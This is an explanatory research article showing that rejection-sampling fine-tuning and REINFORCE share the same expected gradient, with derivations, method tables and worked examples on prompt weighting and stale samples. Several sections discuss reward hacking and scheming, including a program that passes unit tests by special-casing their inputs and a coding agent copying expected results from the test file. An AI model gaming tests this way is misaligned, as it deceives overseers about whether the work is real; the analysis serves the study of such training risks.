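# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as policy gradient with binary rewards, and what this means for the safety of imitation

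## Training a model on its own approved answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) improves a language model by training it on its own answers. Developers draw several answers to each question from the model, check them, discard the ones that fail, and train the model on the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining on raw text, Lambert (2026) counts RFT among the most widely used and least documented methods for fitting models to human preferences.

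Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is hard to classify because it uses the same training step that developers use to make a model copy human writers, but chooses the training text using a score, as in reinforcement learning. Some arguments about AI safety treat imitation and reinforcement learning as very different in risk, so the classification matters.

### Policies, losses and rewards

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the example of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for which the model puts out 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To sample an answer, a program picks one token at random according to these numbers, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends.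 A setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the likeliest token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The usual symbol for a policy is π.

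Pretraining fits π to an enormous body of text by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, but only 0.22 if the model gave it 0.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss to train the model to imitate good answers in a much smaller collection of prompts and answers. In the classic version, people write these answers, which is laborious. Patel remarks that people find it a lot easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one.

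Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers, without example answers to copy. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the standard set-up, in which a reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each answer and the model is trained to raise the expected reward of the answers it samples. With these rewards, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate p, the probability that one sampled answer earns a 1. The verifier, which assigns the rewards, can be a unit test for code, an answer key, a person, or a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer) with a threshold.

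The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for language models in which the program samples an answer, looks up its reward, and changes the model's parameters to raise the answer's log-probability in proportion to the reward. Rewarded answers become more probable, so the next batch of samples contains more of them.

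*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the usual distinction, which is that SFT trains on prompts and responses from expert annotators, while reinforcement learning updates a model from its own generations using a reward. RFT fits neither description, because it has no expert annotator and its loss contains no reward.

### One prompt through the loop

Consider the prompt "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and burns 5 rolls. How many good rolls are left?" The answer in the key is 43.

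1. The developers sample eight answers from the model. Four end in wrong numbers (53, 48, 41 and 28). Two multiply 4 by 12 and subtract 5. One counts three full trays and a fourth with 7 good rolls. The last one has 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 5 = 43, two slips that happen to cancel.
2. A script compares each final number with the key. It marks four answers with a 1 and four with a 0, which puts the pass rate for this prompt at roughly one half.
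3. The four accepted samples go into a training file, each next to the prompt. The script deletes the others.
4. The developers run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the file. The cross-entropy loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens of the accepted answers, the mistaken "46" included.
5. They may then stop, or sample from the new model and go round again.

The fourth step does not use a reward, so the training program would compute the same loss if a human tutor had written the same four answers. The score is used only earlier, to select which answers go into the file.

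Answers in which mistakes cancel out, like the one above, are a nuisance in practice. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used Python to check the calculations in each sampled solution and dropped solutions with a wrong step, even if the final number was right. A verifier this strict would have accepted three of the baker's eight answers.

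The loop also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the pass rate on a prompt is one in a thousand, eight samples will contain an accepted answer less than 1% of the time, and a prompt with no accepted answer adds no training data in that round.

### From board games to chat models

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the first method in this family, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They trained a neural network to play the board game Hex by having it predict the moves of an "expert", a search program that ran 10,000 simulations for every move. The trained network then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated. With language models, the name now covers repeated rounds of RFT, in which plain sampling and a filter replace the tree search.

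In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write a rationale followed by an answer, then trained it on the rationales that led to correct answers. The model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. They also noted that this procedure approximates a policy gradient, the kind of update used in REINFORCE.

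Four versions followed in 2023. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, used a reward model to choose which answers to train on. They presented the method as a more stable alternative to PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm then standard for training on human feedback, and one that used less memory. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta applied much the same idea to its chat models. Yuan and colleagues introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, called their version ReST-EM and ran several rounds of it on competition mathematics and programming. Training on filtered samples improved their models more than training on human-written solutions did, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

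| Method | What it keeps | Which model it then trains |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, 2017 | The search program's move in each sampled position | A new network, from scratch |
| STaR, 2022 | One rationale per problem if it reaches the right answer; for failed problems, one that the model writes with the answer as a hint | The original pretrained model, every round |
| RAFT, 2023 | The highest-scoring of K answers to each prompt | The current model |
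| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | The highest-scoring of K answers; in later versions also the best answers from earlier ones | The base model, for every new version |
| RFT, 2023 | Correct solutions with distinct lists of equations, plus the human-written ones | The pretrained model, once |
| ReST-EM, 2023 | Solutions with a reward of 1 | The base model, every round |

Picking the best of K answers always yields a training example, even if all K are bad, whereas an answer key can reject them all. The middle column does not show this difference. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled on problems the model could not solve, because those problems yielded no training examples. They therefore showed the model the correct answer, asked for a rationale, and deleted the hint from the training text. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions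 with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

The variety of accepted samples matters more than their number, because a model learns little from training on a right answer it already gives nearly every time. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 solutions for each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct, and training on those raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after).

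As the last column shows, most of these methods go back to an early model in each round and train it afresh on the newest file. Zelikman and colleagues did so to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave similar scores on the trained task to continuing from the previous round's model, but much better transfer to other tasks. Selection can still build up through the data, because the new file comes from a model that the previous filter has already shaped. The Llama 2 team saw something similar. Its third version, which trained only on samples from the second, got worse at some things, such as rhyming lines of verse, so the team mixed in the best samples from all earlier versions.

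### The method in current pipelines

Reinforcement learning with verifiers has since become the main way to train models on mathematics and code, but developers have mostly combined it with RFT. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still describes the older pattern, in which a reward model picks the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt for the fine-tuning set. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes alternating the two methods to train a model that handles images and text. After each reinforcement-learning run, the developers collected the model's correct answers to hard new prompts, included them in the data for the next supervised stage, and started the next run from the fine-tuned model. They did this four times, with the same verifiers in both stages.

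*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage produces a model that reasons well, and that model writes four attempts per question. A filter that includes the first stage's correctness check leaves about a million examples. The developers train a clean pretrained checkpoint on these examples and use the result to start the second stage. "Its own answers" is a loose description here, since one model writes the text and an earlier version of it learns from it. The phrase fits Llama 2 even less well, because its developers trained the smaller models on accepted samples from the largest.

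RFT is also common for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training them; for programming tasks, RFT drops every run whose final patch fails the tests. *ActICL* (2026) fine-tunes each of its models on about 4,000 of that model's own runs, all with valid tool calls and fully correct answers, using the standard cross-entropy loss. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which studies agents that answer weather questions, treats RFT, reinforcement learning, and RFT followed by reinforcement learning as alternatives for the same stage of training.

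The filter in *Zephyrus-R1* selects for more than correctness. An eligible run must earn full credit, call the required tool and end in a properly formatted answer. The smaller of the developers' two models got full credit with the required tool in 31.7% of its runs, and the larger in 55.0%. The developers keep at most two eligible runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Each of these preferences is a small piece of reward design, even though it is implemented in a data-preparation script.

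Researchers also use RFT as a baseline. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with up to 15 rounds of RFT. In each round, the model generates five new answers per question, and one correct answer is kept at random.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

Reward hacking means passing the verifier's check in a way its designers did not intend. When the verifier is a learned reward model, *Llama 2* describes the symptom as a high score from the reward model and a low one from human judges.

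Scheming means behaving well in training to keep, or later pursue, aims the trainers would reject. Unlike a hacked answer, which has a flaw that a careful enough reader could find, a schemer's answer may be exactly the one the trainers hoped for.

Whether RFT makes either of these more or less likely seems to depend on what kind of training it is, and the people who explain and use it classify it differently. Patel introduces rejection sampling with supervised fine-tuning, as a way to get more data for it, before turning to reinforcement learning proper. *Llama 2* lists it next to PPO as one of "two RL algorithms" and adds that the two differ less once sampling happens in repeated rounds. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because RFT uses the loss function of imitation learning and the data selection of reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear which of the two a safety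 argument should be based on.

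## Why the two gradients are the same

When the samples come from the model's current parameters, RFT and REINFORCE move those parameters in the same direction on average, so "imitation" and "reinforcement learning" describe the same update. Zelikman and colleagues gave a short version of the argument when they introduced STaR, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) extended it to several algorithms. The proof uses little more than the rule for differentiating a logarithm.

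### The derivation

Take one prompt, and let R(y) stand for the reward of an answer y, either 1 or 0. The pass rate p is the total probability of the approved answers:

p = Σ R(y) π(y)

where Σ adds up over all possible answers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine π. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each parameter changes, so a small step along ∇p raises the pass rate.

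The derivative of a logarithm gives the log-derivative rule:

∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), or equivalently ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y)

With this rule, ∇p becomes something a program can estimate by sampling.

1. The verifier stays the same when the parameters change, so only π(y) contributes to the gradient: ∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).
2. By the rule, ∇p = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y).
3. A sum weighted by π(y) is an average over answers drawn from the model, so ∇p = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)], where E stands for that average.

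The sum in step 2 runs over too many answers to compute. The average in step 3 can be estimated from a batch of samples, and this estimate is the REINFORCE update.

Among the accepted samples that RFT trains on, the answer y turns up with probability R(y) π(y) / p. That is zero for a rejected answer, and for an approved one it is the original probability scaled up so that the total comes to 1. Lowering the cross-entropy loss on an answer means raising log π(y). The average gradient over accepted samples is therefore

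E[∇ log π(y) | y accepted] = Σ (R(y) π(y) / p) ∇ log π(y) = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

The sum is the one from step 2 divided by p, and the last equality is the log-derivative rule again, applied to p.

The expected RFT update is the REINFORCE update multiplied by 1/p, where p is the pass rate. The two updates always point in the same direction, but the RFT update is twice as long at a pass rate of one half and a hundred times as long at one in a hundred. With a single prompt, changing the learning rate (which scales each training step) cancels the difference in length.

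The equality of the two gradients assumes that the samples come from the current model. After a training step, the saved samples come from an earlier version of the model, so the equality is only approximate.

### A worked example with a reward hack

Suppose the prompt is a request for a short program, unit tests serve as the verifier, and the model has only three possible answers. Answer A, with probability 0.20, is a correct program. Answer B, with probability 0.05, is a hack that passes the tests by checking for their inputs and returning the expected outputs without computing them. Answer C, with probability 0.75, is wrong and fails the tests. The pass rate is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

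Let the parameters be three numbers called logits, one per answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so raising one logit makes its answer likelier at the expense of the other two. The slope of log π(y) with respect to an answer's own logit is 1 minus the answer's probability. With respect to any other logit, it is minus that other answer's probability. This gives the push that each possible sample would exert if the model trained on it:

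| Sampled answer | Probability | Push on A's logit | Push on B's logit | Push on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| B (hack) | 0.05 | −0.20 | +0.95 | −0.75 |
| C (wrong) | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

REINFORCE weights each row by its probability and its reward, so the row for C drops out.

- A's logit: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × (−0.20) = 0.15
- B's logit: 0.20 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0375
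- C's logit: 0.20 × (−0.75) + 0.05 × (−0.75) = −0.1875

In RFT, the training file contains only A and B, in the proportion 0.20 to 0.05, so four-fifths of the examples are correct programs and one-fifth are hacks.

- A's logit: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.6
- B's logit: 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.15
- C's logit: 0.8 × (−0.75) + 0.2 × (−0.75) = −0.75

Each number is four times its REINFORCE counterpart because 1/p = 4. If the trainer adds the second set of numbers to the logits, the probabilities become roughly 0.47 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.46 for C. REINFORCE with a learning rate four times as large produces the same probabilities.

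Both methods raised the hack's share of answers from 5% to 7.5%. The hack's logit gets a smaller push than the correct program's only because the model produced the hack less often. The REINFORCE push on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times (R − p), and both answers have the same R. Switching to a cross-entropy loss does not make training distinguish between them.

A real model has billions of shared parameters instead of one logit per answer, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. The two gradients are still equal, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized.

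### Without the filter, the average push is zero

If the verifier approved everything, the pass rate would be 1 whatever the parameters were, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

We can check this in the table by weighting each row by its probability. The column for A's logit then sums to 0.16 − 0.01 − 0.15 = 0, and the other two columns also sum to zero. A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples still moves a little with every batch, because no batch matches the probabilities exactly, but the expected movement is zero. On average, the whole learning signal in RFT therefore comes from which rows the verifier deletes.

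It follows that, on average, giving failures a reward of −1 instead of 0 changes only the size of the update. With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected gradient is 2∇p. *SRFT* (2025) splits this version of reinforcement learning into one part that raises the probability of correct answers, which has the form of supervised fine-tuning, and another that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reduces this to RFT by assuming that right and wrong answers produce equal and opposite gradients at the steps where they differ. The assumption is unnecessary for the average, because the zero result means both parts contribute the same expected update. They can differ in a finite batch, which is why failed samples matter in practice.

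In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to removing the filter. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video-game projects from short briefs. The strict filter accepted a project only if it launched without errors. The lenient filter just opened and closed the project, and it accepted 887 of 888 samples, of which 73 would have passed the strict filter. For each filter, the researchers then trained on 67 accepted projects plus the same reference projects. On types of game absent from training, the starting model's projects launched without errors 8.8% of the time. One round with the lenient filter left the rate at 8.6%, while one round with the strict filter raised it to 13.6% and three rounds raised it to 42.2%. They retrained from the base model in each round, so this is not a direct measurement of the gradient,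 but the lenient filter's near-zero effect is about what the algebra would suggest.

The zero result also requires sampling from the model's own distribution, at temperature 1 and without excluding any tokens. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, prove the result and then deliberately break this condition. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a changed temperature and truncation, which removes the least likely tokens at every step. They then fine-tuned on the solutions without checking whether any were correct. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored at most 43.5% when they adjusted its temperature.

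The paper's explanation is that truncated tokens never appear in the training text, so the update pushes each one down in proportion to its current probability. Where only one continuation makes sense, this removes a tail of bad options. The correctness of the samples had little to do with the result. In a stress test at temperature 2 with no truncation, about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, yet training on them still brought the model to 48.1%. A model trained with RFT on samples drawn at any setting other than temperature 1 without truncation therefore learns from the sampling rule as well as the verifier.

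If a coin toss decides each reward, R is independent of y, and the expected gradient is again zero. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

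One explanation for the reported gains from random rewards is clipping, a rule in PPO-style algorithms that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Clipping could bias the average update towards outputs the model already prefers. Another explanation is contamination of the training data with test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, this model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. A third view is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that the strength of the model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that some researchers found no consistent gain from random rewards and attribute the reported ones to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. The dispute remains open. Clipping departs from plain REINFORCE, so it could make the average update from random rewards nonzero. Memorised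 problems could not do this by themselves, though they might let a small accidental update cause a large change in score.

### Copying someone else's answers

The gradient cancels only when the model trains on its own samples. When people write the answers, the cross-entropy gradient doesn't average to zero, even without a filter. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient that uses a fixed dataset instead of fresh samples and gives everything in it the same positive weight.

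*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison exact. It rewrites the supervised gradient as an average over the model's own samples, where an answer earns a reward only if it matches the human's answer word for word. For this average to equal the supervised gradient, the reward must be multiplied by 1/π(y), the inverse of the model's probability of the demonstrated answer. In the three-answer example, a human demonstration of A would count five times as much as A does under REINFORCE. If the model had given A a probability of one in a thousand, the demonstration would count a thousand times as much.

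RFT has the factor 1/p instead, which is the same for every accepted answer to a prompt. RFT can make the model's existing answers more common, but it cannot train on an answer the model never samples. Training on a human demonstration can make text more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalization to the 1/π factor. When they cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained an average of 15.66 points over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.09 from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

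Imitation of human text and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) use the same loss function, but their updates are quite different. An argument that imitation is safe because it copies people depends on people having written the text, and in RFT the model wrote it.

### How much each prompt counts

With many prompts, 1/p varies across prompts, so it can no longer be ignored as a constant. The objective that developers optimize then depends on how they assemble the training file.

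Suppose they draw N answers to each prompt and the verifier approves K of them. They can keep all K, add up the gradients and divide by the number drawn:

(1/N) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write RAFT with binary rewards as a sum of log-probabilities over all accepted answers, so a prompt with eight accepted samples supplies eight examples. The gradient of this sum matches the REINFORCE estimate for the batch term by term, so the two methods agree even before any averaging. The objective is the mean of p over prompts. Dividing by the size of the file, as training code often does, only rescales the update.

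Alternatively, the developers can give every prompt the same total weight by dividing by K instead of N. Keeping one accepted answer per prompt at random, as *Beyond Reasoning* did for its baseline, has the same effect on average. The objective is then close to the mean of log p. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, this scales up ∇p most for prompts on which the model rarely succeeds.

The expected update only approximates ∇ log p because some prompts yield no accepted answer. *ANCORA* (2026), which presents a method for training on self-generated problems, shows that it equals ∇ log p times the chance of at least one success in N samples, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A single success in eight samples counts eight times as much as under REINFORCE, and in general a success counts at most N times as much.

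GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, weights prompts in yet another way. It subtracts the average reward of the answers to a prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses all these methods as a weight on ∇p that depends only on the pass rate. For GRPO, that weight is approximately 1/√(p(1 − p)). Some values:

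| Training rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or RFT that keeps every accepted sample | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 10 |
| RFT with equal weight per prompt, 10 samples each | 9.6 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| RFT with equal weight per prompt, unlimited samples | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO differs from the others in the last column because it also puts a high weight on prompts the model nearly always passes.

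Davis and Recht put these rules into a single family. Each one, they show, climbs the average over prompts of some increasing function h(p). For REINFORCE, h(p) = p. For rejection sampling with equal weight per prompt, h is close to log p, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. They also work out exactly what rejection sampling optimizes when it draws M answers per prompt:

h_M(p) = log p + H_M + Σ (1 − p)ʳ / r, with the sum running over r = M + 1, M + 2, …

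H_M is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which does not depend on p and so does not affect the gradient. The remaining sum measures how far the objective is from the logarithm, and it shrinks as M grows. With M = 1 the expression reduces to p, so rejection sampling with one draw per prompt is REINFORCE. To optimize log p exactly, developers can sample each prompt until a fixed number of answers pass. This takes about 1/p draws per accepted answer, so it requires many draws on the hard prompts, to which the logarithm gives more weight.

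Researchers disagree about which h is best. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* favours the logarithm, because ordinary supervised training maximizes the log-probability of the right answer. In its maze experiments, a small model trained with the log-like rule and 4 samples per maze outperformed one trained with a REINFORCE variant and 128 samples. On mathematics, two Qwen3 models trained with the log-like rule matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to find a correct answer with a perfect verifier. On grade-school problems, the log-like rule overtook the others only after about 30 passes through the data.

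Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They note that log p is not a true maximum-likelihood objective when a prompt has several correct answers. For a single question, maximizing any increasing h is the same as maximizing p, and a sufficiently flexible model that fully maximized any of them would put all its probability on approved answers. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, takes a position in between and argues that the best weighting depends on the evaluation metric, on how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and on the noise in the estimates. The experiments show that the weighting changes how training goes over a realistic number of steps, which Davis and Recht allow for. But the disagreement is about how much weight to give each prompt, since all of the rules reward the same answers.

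This changes little when rewards are graded. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the log objective to scores between 0 and 1 by averaging the log-probability of exceeding each possible threshold. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, this average reduces to log p.

The weighting affects reward hacking in one way. Zheng notes that when K of N samples pass, REINFORCE multiplies their average gradient by K/N, while the equal-weight rule doesn't scale it down. A model might be unable to solve a prompt honestly but pass it with a hack once in a hundred tries. If the developers keep every accepted sample, the hack is a small part of a training set made up mostly of answers to easier prompts. If they weight prompts equally, the hack has as much influence, whenever it appears, as all the accepted answers to an easy prompt combined.

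### Runs of many steps

So far an answer has been a single choice. Written answers consist of many tokens, and an agent's run also includes replies from its tools. Let s₁, s₂, … be the successive situations (states) in a run and a₁, a₂, … the model's actions. The log-probability of the run, given its first state, is a sum of two parts:

log P(run) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first part belongs to the model. The second describes how the environment responds, for example which error message a given command produces. The environment's behaviour does not depend on the model's parameters, so the second part has zero gradient and drops out:

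∇p = E[R(run) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The developers only have to run the environment; they don't need a formula for it. Dividing by p gives the average gradient over accepted runs, as before.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and its action as the next token. When the model answers a question without tools, the environment only appends that token. When it uses tools, the transcript also contains text the model did not write, such as file contents or test output. The training program has to leave those tokens out of the loss. Otherwise the cross-entropy step would also train the model to predict tool output, and its gradient would no longer match the REINFORCE gradient.

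Dividing by length causes a smaller mismatch. The formula sums the gradients of all tokens in a run, but programs often divide this sum by the number of tokens, which gives each token of a short answer more weight. Xiong and colleagues do this in their token-level version of REINFORCE. If both methods divide in the same way, their gradients still match, though neither follows ∇p exactly.

The reward multiplies the whole sum, so fine-tuning on an accepted run raises the log-probability of the run as a whole, including any reasoning before the answer, even though the verifier may have checked only the last line. In Zelikman and colleagues' formula for STaR, for instance, the reward depends only on the answer, but the gradient covers the rationale as well.

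Averaged over many samples, the push on a token at a given point in a run is proportional to how much that token changes the chance of eventual approval. This change is the (R − p) of the three-answer example in another form. A token that doesn't change the chance of approval gets no push on average.

For example, training on just the baker's answer in which two mistakes cancelled raises the probability of writing "4 × 12 = 46". But most answers that begin with this slip end in a wrong total, so the slip lowers the chance of approval, and the same procedure makes it rarer over many fresh samples. By contrast, when a coding agent opens the test file and copies out the expected results, opening the file raises its chance of approval, so both methods make that step more common, along with any reasoning that leads to it.

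## Where the two methods come apart

The two updates match on average when the trainer draws fresh samples, gives failures no weight, takes one small step, and uses a plain sum of log-probabilities as the loss. Training runs usually violate at least one of these conditions. The program-writing example shows the effect of violating each one. The model writes a correct program (A) with probability 0.20, a program that hacks the tests (B) with probability 0.05, and a failing program (C) with probability 0.75.

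### Failed samples and baselines

RFT deletes failed samples, whereas most policy-gradient code keeps them and gives them a negative weight. The code does this by subtracting a number b, the baseline, from every reward. With fresh samples, the average update becomes

E[(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)] = ∇p − b E[∇ log π(y)] = ∇p

The term with b vanishes because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all the answers the model samples, before any filtering. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

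Suppose b is the pass rate, 0.25. An approved answer then has a weight of 0.75 and a failed one a weight of −0.25. The average push on A's logit is

0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.75 × (−0.20) + 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.20) = 0.15

which is the figure that REINFORCE gave without a baseline. A quarter of it now comes from failures, since pushing C down pushes A up.

The baseline reduces the variance of the single-sample gradient for A's logit from 0.1075 to 0.0525, so the trainer needs about half as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

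GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *SPPO* (2026) derives the resulting weights for a prompt with pass rate p, which are √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. At a pass rate of 0.25 these are 1.73 and −0.58. At 0.99 they are 0.10 and −9.95, so a rare failure on an easy prompt counts about a hundred times as much as a success. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, every weight is zero, and neither GRPO nor RFT learns anything from that prompt.

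Developers can also move the baseline away from the pass rate. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a baseline of p + δ gives successes a weight of 1 − p − δ and failures a weight of −(p + δ). Setting δ to −p makes these weights 1 and 0, which is RFT. Varying δ moves training gradually between RFT and methods that penalize failures heavily, but with fresh samples the average update is the same for every δ.

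According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), this freedom disappears when the samples come from a different model. The paper analyses a method that lowers the baseline to weaken the push against failures, on the grounds that another model's failures are not especially useful to learn from. It shows that lowering the baseline amounts to training on a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

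### Training on a saved file

RFT usually takes many training steps on one set of accepted samples. After the first step, the samples are stale, meaning an earlier version of the model produced them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that in practical systems, the model that generates answers and the model being trained inevitably differ.

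Let μ be the distribution that produced the file and π the model in training. The pass rate of π is then an average over samples from μ, provided that each one carries the weight π(y)/μ(y):

p = Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ μ(y) R(y) × π(y)/μ(y)

This reweighting is called importance sampling. Ordinary RFT leaves the weight out, so it no longer climbs p itself. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use an older result to show what it climbs instead. Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting π(y)/μ(y) in place of u gives

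p ≥ p₀ + Σ μ(y) R(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

where p₀ is the pass rate of the model that produced the file. On the right-hand side, only log π(y) changes during training. Its weighted sum is p₀ times the average log-probability of the accepted samples, which is the quantity that RFT raises. RFT on a saved file therefore climbs a lower bound on the expected reward.

At the start π equals μ, every ratio is 1, and the bound equals the pass rate. The slopes also match there, which is another way to see why the first step agrees with REINFORCE. Later the two separate. If the model reaches probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, its true pass rate is 0.60, but the bound is

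0.25 + 0.20 × log(0.5/0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.47

| Probabilities of A, B and C | True pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.75 (start) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30, 0.07, 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.95, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The last two rows matter for reward hacking. A model that hacks 1% of the time scores worse on the bound than one that hacks 20% of the time, and the gap is far larger than the gap between their pass rates. This is because a fifth of the file is hacks, and the cross-entropy loss is high for any model that gives them little probability. As the probability of B approaches zero, the bound falls to minus infinity, even if the model passes every test honestly.

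*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the same bound with the factor p₀ but without the constant terms. That version is true but uninformative as a number, because an average log-probability is never positive and any pass rate is already at least zero. With the constants, the bound equals the pass rate at the start of training.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If a model picks at random, the filtered dataset contains twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model trained on that data pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would give 1. They attribute the shortfall to the information lost by discarding failed pulls. But drawing fresh samples from the trained model and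 filtering again would also fix the problem without using any failures, because each round doubles the odds of pulling right. The average reward rises to 0.90 after the second round and 0.94 after the third.

Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to put importance weights back into the supervised loss. With the current model in the numerator, the average gradient is ∇p again. But the weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability the old one did, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate a batch. Qin and Springenberg therefore put a lagging copy of the model in the numerator and limit the weights. Any choice of numerator gives a valid lower bound, and the bound tightens as the copy approaches the current model.

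### Negative weights on stale samples

The lower bound limits what RFT can gain from an old file of samples, but it also keeps training stable. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the objective has a maximum, which the model reaches by matching the accepted samples. Le Roux and colleagues show that giving stale failures negative weights removes this maximum. Training then rewards the model for lowering the log-probability of those failures, which has no lower limit.

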